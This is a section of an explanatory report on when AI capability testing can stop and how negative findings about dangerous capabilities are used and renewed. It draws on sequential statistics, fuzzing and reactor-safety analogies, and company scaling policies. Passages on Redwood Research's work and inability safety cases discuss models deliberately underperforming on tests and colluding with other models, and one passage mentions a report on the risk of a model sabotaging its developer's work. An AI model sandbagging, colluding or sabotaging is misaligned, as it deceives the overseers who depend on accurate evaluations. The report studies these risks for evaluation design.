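Costs also vary too much between tasks for one economical budget to suit them all. At Irregular's limit of 1,000 turns, runs cost an average of less than $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

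### Waiting for reach to stop rising

AISI's mid-2026 article on test-time compute said that AISI was working on a rule aimed more directly at what a model can do. The rule would define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach had stopped rising with more compute. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covered the article on 3 July. AISI does not appear to have published a definition since then, so it is unclear how flat the curve of reach against compute would have to be, or over what range of budgets.

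In the related study by McFadyen and colleagues, reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Requiring two successes excludes lucky one-offs, but also real capabilities that rarely show. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five. Too few attempts are therefore another reason a plateau in reach could mislead.

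AISI wants to use reach to tell whether a model is weak or the test gave it too few resources. This should work best when the model solves some tasks and testers can see it solve harder ones as the budget grows. If the model solves nothing, its reach stays at zero from the first token, so on a literal reading even the smallest budget would be informative.

Knowing how long the tasks take people helps avoid this mistake. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task a person could finish in an hour, and billions for a week's work. It also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models couldn't. So if a test consists of week-long tasks, a score that stays flat between 10 and 50 million tokens is weak evidence that the model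 can't do them.

If testers measured a plateau in reach, they could conclude that more tokens probably wouldn't help the same model and scaffold solve more tasks in the set.

### Checking the results as they arrive

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts, a tester needs 29 failures in a row. The tester could also plan 46 attempts and allow one success, 61 and allow two, or 76 and allow three. Each plan is valid if the tester chooses it beforehand. The 95% confidence no longer holds if the tester extends the test from 29 attempts to 46 after seeing a success, extends it again after seeing another, and stops once the results meet one of these limits.

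If the true success rate is exactly 10%, the first check has a 4.7% chance of wrongly suggesting that the rate is lower. A tester who also checks after 46, 61 and 76 attempts has a 10.3% chance of making this mistake at least once, about twice the advertised error rate. With unlimited checks, the tester is certain to make it eventually, because at some check there will by chance be few enough successes to suggest a lower rate.

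Sequential tests take the repeated checks into account. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, traces them to Abraham Wald, who developed them for quality control in the 1940s. In Wald's test, the tester chooses two success rates in advance, such as a worrying 10% and an acceptable 1%, and updates a ratio after every attempt:

*ratio = probability of the results so far if the rate is 10% ÷ their probability if the rate is 1%*

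Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by 10. To keep the chance of each kind of error at about 5%, the tester accepts the higher rate if the ratio reaches 19, accepts the lower rate if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing. The tester can therefore accept the lower rate if the first 31 attempts all fail, or the higher rate if two of the first 19 succeed. It takes about 24 more failures to cancel out one success.

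The test shows only that the results fit one of the two chosen rates much better than the other. If the true rate is 4%, the test could end with either rate as the better fit.

Later methods, known as anytime-valid, guarantee a maximum error rate however often the tester checks the results and whatever the reason for stopping. They build on a result about betting that Jean Ville proved in 1939. In a simple example, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model succeeds at least 10% of the time, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 10%. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. A tester who tracks the bets can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the gambler has $20.

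One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 after each failure and divides it by 10 after each success. The table compares how many attempts this bet requires with how many a test planned in advance requires.

| Successes seen | Attempts needed if planned in advance | Attempts needed with constant checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 |
| 1 | 46 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 |

Testers who check results as they go have little reason to rely on a fixed-sample limit, because a rule that allows checking at any time requires only three extra attempts if they find nothing.

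Elicitation causes a different problem because Wald's test assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, while elicitors change prompts and scaffolds to raise that chance. The betting method remains valid when the chance changes, but it then rejects only the claim that *every* attempt had at least a 10% chance of success. Thirty failures with a bad scaffold and two with a good one would reject that claim but reveal almost nothing about the good scaffold.

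### Stopping when an estimate is precise

Pilditch, who works at AISI, wrote optstop, a tool that ends a test once the test has measured a model's score precisely enough. It judges precision by the width of a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, given the data and a starting assumption. The tool stops testing when the interval is narrower than a limit the tester sets, such as five percentage points, or when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

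Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. It would have saved 57% to 97% of them. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pilditch argues that Bayesian methods allow repeated checks because their conclusions depend on the data and the starting assumption, whatever the reason for stopping. Even so, the intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

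Stopping at a target precision is also risky when a model almost always fails. A run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that finding a single rare success can be the purpose of the test. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is. In a simplified calculation for a single task that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed for a five-point interval from 68 to 348. None of the nine trial settings triggered this safeguard, because the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

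A tester who stops by this rule can report an average score for a set of tasks, but the average may hide occasional success on one of them. The method also requires the attempts in each group to be interchangeable and in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing tasks in response to earlier results can invalidate the stopping decision. Rewriting the prompt after every failure creates a similar problem.

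Simpler rules can be worse at showing that a model lacks a capability. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the manual for its testing software Inspect, suggests skipping the remaining repeats of a task after consistently right or wrong answers. This saves money when comparing models. But a model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing the first three, and a tester who stopped then would miss the capability.

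### Testing again after a failure

A test may also produce the event that testers hoped to rule out. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) examined what testers should do next, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The power company wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. Testers who start with no information about the software's reliability need 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure to show this.

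If the software fails, engineers have to find and fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the evidence of the failure. A program that fails exactly once in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of passing the test each time. If none of the repairs improved it, it would still have an even chance of passing at least once in 69 tests.

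Littlewood and Wright instead count every simulated emergency and every failure since testing began. One version of their rule requires 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the other requires a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 emergencies without failing. Both require the same number of tests if there are no failures, but the numbers soon diverge when there are.

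| Failures so far | Total tests needed to limit the failure rate | Total tests needed to predict 46 emergencies without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first version, if the software fails the 1,000th test, it must pass another 5,635 tests after being repaired. If it fails the last test, it must pass only 2,033 more. Under the prediction version, a failure in the last test requires another 4,627 tests, slightly more than in the original test.

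Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction version for safety-critical software because it addresses what the operator wants to know and always makes the next test longer after a failure. Showing that a failure rate is probably below a limit doesn't show how high the rate could be if it is above the limit.

They assume that one emergency doesn't affect the next, that the simulator represents real emergencies, and that observers can tell whether the software responded correctly. They also assume that a repair never makes the software less reliable, an assumption they admit isn't cautious enough.

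A developer who finds a dangerous capability, trains the model not to show it and tests again is in a similar position. The lesson that the second test should usually be longer seems sound. However, the training may only have suppressed the capability. Repeating the same prompts thousands of times could then measure the suppression very precisely without showing whether other prompts still elicit the capability. There is also no agreed distribution of attacks to draw the test from, because attackers look for whatever works.

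The reactor test was also only one part of the evidence, and the licence was based on other arguments. A failure rate of one in 1,000 was acceptable because the reactor had a simpler backup system that didn't depend on software. At $10 a run, 4,602 attempts at one hacking puzzle would cost about $46,000.

### Counting what has appeared only once

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer can run for weeks without finding one, so its users need to know what further inputs might reveal. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the method while working on the German navy's Enigma codes.

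*chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ number of things seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs*

If a fuzzer has tried 1,000 inputs and seen three behaviours exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Three of the inputs each revealed a behaviour that none of the other 999 did, so each would have revealed something new even if it had been tried last. The next input should have roughly the same chance of doing so.

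In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing program, and each new path through the code counted as a discovery. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Any new kind of crash would also have counted as a discovery, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

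The estimate is more reliable than the time since the last discovery, which fuzzer users might otherwise rely on. The last discovery was 18 minutes old at the 12-hour mark but only 31 seconds old at the 24-hour mark, even though discoveries had become much rarer.

Engineers can stop once the estimated chance falls below a level they have chosen. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a campaign ends when the fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches of the program in 15 minutes. Engineers can use such a threshold to draw a conclusion about the next input or the next few minutes. A fuzzer can try more than a thousand inputs a second, so even a chance of 0.8 in a million per input meant a new path about every 15 minutes.

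Böhme notes that the conclusion covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate, and that it depends on how the fuzzer chooses them. Many fuzzers save inputs that led to something new and modify them further, which raises the chance of finding a particular error as the campaign goes on. The 2018 experiments suggested that the estimate still worked reasonably well, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concludes that the simple estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

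The estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program in which one unusual input runs about a thousand new pieces of code at once. After 100 inputs, the fuzzer has reached 1,021 pieces exactly once, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. In their experiments, an engineer using the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much testing time before stopping.

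An AI tester could apply the formula to the different strategies a model tries or the different tasks it solves. If three strategies each appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the formula would give a 0.3% chance of a new one in the next run with the same prompt and scaffold. But a good elicitor works more like the adaptive fuzzers. If the elicitor studies the three rare strategies and builds a better prompt from them, the chance of something new may be far higher than 0.3%. If the model keeps failing in the same few ways, the estimate drops to zero, but that may only mean that this prompt won't produce anything new.

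### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would appear among many more queries than they had tested. A query that gets a harmless answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one if someone sends it again. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it as follows:

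1. They estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer or by generating many answers.
2. They take the ten highest values and transform them so that they should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.
3. They extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

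The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which Wang and colleagues also used to model late discoveries in sandbox runs.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. These large relative errors occurred mostly when the probabilities were tiny.

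Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In a smaller experiment that generated complete answers and checked them for useful content, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

A developer can use the forecasts as a stopping rule by deciding in advance how much risk to accept. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecasts after release to predict how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for unseen queries, but estimates each query's risk more efficiently.

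This is the only one of these methods designed to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared in ordinary testing. It still needs a measurable trace of that behaviour, because it cannot extrapolate if every query has an estimated probability of zero. When 100 answers per query produced too few estimates above zero, Jones and colleagues generated 500. For hacking tasks at $10 a run, even 100 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts would cost $1 million.

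The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Better elicitation changes the kind of query, so a forecast based on plain requests does not cover an expert with a new scaffold.

### What the rules need from the tester

All these rules depend on a clearly defined target. The reactor software either shuts the reactor down or fails to, and a hacking puzzle is solved when the flag is found. "Could help with a serious attack" is too vague for these rules until someone specifies which tasks to test and what counts as success.

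Testers also need to know how effort relates to discovery. Wald's test and the reactor rules assume a constant chance of discovery per attempt, the fuzzing estimate uses discoveries made only once, and Jones and colleagues extend a line fitted to the riskiest queries. AI testers can measure how capability changes with the number of tokens used, but they have no comparable curve for expert effort. Another week of an expert's ideas may add nothing or may suddenly make the model succeed.

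The test conditions must represent those in which people will rely on the result. The reactor's operators could agree on a simulator because emergencies are not designed to exploit weaknesses in the software. Attackers look for such weaknesses, so Barnett and Thiergart's condition that testers be better at elicitation than attackers also matters here.

Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the reactor, the limit was a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, and the 4,602 tests followed from those two numbers. The five-point interval in optstop and the lowest cost per success are targets for precision and economy, and neither accounts for how much harm a missed capability could do.

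## How negative capability findings are used and renewed

A developer who concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability can release it with fewer safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the levels that called for stricter ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the stricter protections in place in time, so a negative finding also allowed it to keep building.

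OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar mechanism. OpenAI sets a threshold score for each automated test that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. If a model scores below these thresholds, a group of senior staff may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

How much a negative finding reduces a developer's obligations depends on what else the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry, but concludes that none is High in AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires the same strong security controls as a High rating for hacking, so the negative finding probably reduced OpenAI's obligations very little.

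### A safety case based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the simplest version is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the developer's claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

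Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. They wanted to spell out reasoning that developers were already relying on, often without stating it. The developer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. It can test for the familiar kinds. For new kinds, it needs to monitor the model after release and have plans for revising the safety case or taking the model offline.
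2. Among the familiar attacks, it picks the easiest ones that would do unacceptable harm. In the main example, the model helps someone without technical expertise find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a trainee security specialist could. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks presumably can't help with harder ones.
3. It chooses hacking puzzles that require the same skills, and sets a score that corresponds to the trainee's level. It justifies both with experiments on people or with expert estimates.
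4. It decides whether the model should work alone, with hints from a tester, or as a person's assistant.
5. It runs the tests and shows that the model scored below the threshold.
6. It argues that poor elicitation doesn't explain the low score. The testers must have worked hard enough, and the model must not have withheld its ability.

Elicitation happens in the last step, but how much effort it needs depends on the attackers chosen in the second step. Limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, testers should add tools and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and keep refining until no easily fixable failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when there are "no known approaches that will predictably yield large performance improvements".

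This is a kind of stopping rule, and it depends on what the testers know when they stop. Someone could publish a better technique the following week and undermine the safety case, even though the testers had followed the rule fully.

Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers follow public leaderboards and code repositories. They concede that some people keep their improvements secret, and that a state might have better training examples, such as a private database of software flaws. To allow for this, they propose a threshold low enough that a model could improve somewhat in real use and still be harmless, but they don't say how large that margin should be. A gain as large as the one GPT-4 Turbo got from the Naptime scaffold would have used up most margins.

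The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. If each of the six steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being sound. If the developer is only 70% confident in the elicitation step, that falls to 54%, even if the other five remain at 95%. The model might still be harmless if the argument fails, but the developer would not have shown that it is.

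### Standing in for the adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes elicitation as a process in which a red team of testers takes the place of people who might misuse the model. The red team's failure puts a limit on the risk only if the testers are at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the people they replace.

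For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too.

However, the open-source AI community as a whole is more capable than the red team and may find a better technique later. Redwood Research considers this manageable for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Lone terrorists would have to rely on published techniques, which the red team can also read. The developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and add safeguards if the result changes.

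Repeating the tests on a model with downloadable weights may reveal the danger but can't undo the release. The first red team would have had to do as well as everyone who might later improve the model, and Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't match "the entirety of the ML research community". Goemans and colleagues similarly say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight, because people can copy and redistribute the model. A developer could try to forecast later gains, but the estimates by Davidson and colleagues are too task-specific for that.

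The model itself might behave differently after release. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, and a larger red team doesn't solve it. Developers can train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others, hoping that the training removes any tendency to underperform. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.

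Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms only on colluding with other models. There is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set, where training may never correct the underperformance. But Redwood Research points out that a model that underperforms on very few tasks may have a noticeable gap in its abilities. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it.

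### How a negative finding goes out of date

Sandbox verdicts can also change. Some commercial sandboxes run the same file several times over a month, and reports from infected computers may reveal what every run missed, as eventually happened with SUNBURST. The later evidence usually shows behavior already built into the program or something its operators have sent it since.

A negative finding about an AI model can also become outdated because people find better ways to use the model. Even if testers correctly identified everything anyone could do with it on the release date, someone could build a better scaffold a year later that makes the same weights more dangerous.

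Cheaper computation can have the same effect without a new technique. On AISI's hacking tasks, success kept rising as the token budget doubled, and if the price of tokens halves, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money. The finding that a model failed within 50 million tokens would still be accurate, but it would then apply to an attacker who spends half as much as before.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case in safety-critical industries as a "through-life document", which the operator maintains from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers, but it can't decommission a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so that model's safety case would have to cover a period with no definite end.

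### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic's early policy had numerical requirements for elicitation, safety margins and retesting. Later versions replaced them with more general ones. The table compares these with OpenAI's framework.

| Policy | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold scaling buffer | Three-month interval |
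| Anthropic, October 2024 | Match what potential adversaries would do | Informal estimates of future gains | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after training |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No set amount | No set buffer | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of some new models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Approximate what an adversary could extract | No set buffer | "As needed", and after major changes to how people can use the model |

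Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Tripling both increases effective compute ninefold.

Anthropic's first year under the 2023 policy shows the difficulty with a fixed deadline. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit because staff were still refining their elicitation, which improved the results. Some tests also omitted basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. In one field, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

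In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The reasoning is sensible, but the longer interval gave users more time to benefit from improvements that the last tests hadn't covered. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly available models and some internal ones. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but the policy sets no minimum for elicitation and doesn't require Anthropic to repeat its tests on an unchanged model.

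Each report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication. If someone finds a better way to use an existing model the day after that cut-off, the next report may not appear for almost seven months. Anthropic must publish additional analyses sooner for certain new models that are significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones, but the rules don't mention new techniques that make an old model more capable.

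Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Reporting a negative finding this way is more informative than stating only that the models passed, provided that readers can see the evidence for both points.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is more specific about test set-up. Testers should use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. They should also consider fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

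The framework also calls for a new assessment if OpenAI releases a model's weights, lets users fine-tune it or adds major features in a way that makes the previous assessment inapplicable. This fits Redwood Research's argument, because each change can give users new ways to bring out a capability. For new elicitation techniques, OpenAI promises only to monitor developments and reassess as needed. In August 2026, it said it would develop the framework further.

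### When developers can't rule a capability out

A developer that can't support a negative finding can apply the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that they are necessary. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it could for earlier models.

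In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI had a more urgent case with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level in its framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

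OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident in July.

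On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If the company had treated Astra as below the threshold until it had proof, the model would have gone without the additional safeguards for 25 days. One case can't show how often such precautions are necessary, but here the risk of waiting for certainty would have been easy to underestimate.

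In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-driven research that doubles the pace of AI progress had been met, because of what it expected from future models. The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the declaration was about the company's overall progress.

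The warning may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic recognised this about four months after it happened.

### How a limited budget delays detection

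Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how long testers with limited money might take to notice that models have crossed a danger threshold. The simulation has four parts:

1. Models improve along the trend that METR measured, with their time horizon doubling about every seven months. Bova simulates a test every three months from 2025 to 2030.
2. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to test.
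3. A complete evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves only 10% of the time. Testers who can't afford all of them leave out the hardest first.
4. The testers estimate the model's ability from the remaining tasks and raise the alarm if the estimate reaches the threshold, which is a time horizon of about two weeks.

The hardest tasks take up much of the budget. Suppose a set has one task each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and testing costs $10 per hour of task length. The full set costs $310. Testers with half that amount can afford the four shorter tasks but not the 16-hour one, which alone costs $160 and is the most likely to reveal a new capability.

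Bova compared two ways of estimating ability. One adds up success rates at each level of difficulty, giving more weight to harder levels. With this score, a reduced budget delayed detection and made testers more likely to miss the crossing for the whole period, because a model can't earn points on tasks that testers don't give it. The other method fits METR's S-shaped curve to the results and estimates the time horizon from that. It detected the crossing at about the right time even with a much smaller budget.

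Bova recommends the curve for this reason, but the simulation gives it an advantage because the simulated models succeed and fail according to the same type of curve that the method fits. Real results can be less regular, especially under a low token cap, in which case the alarm could still come late.

The simulation also leaves out poor elicitation, which Bova lists as future work. If testers need several months to find a good scaffold for a new model, their estimate will be too low during that time, even if they have the budget to run every task.
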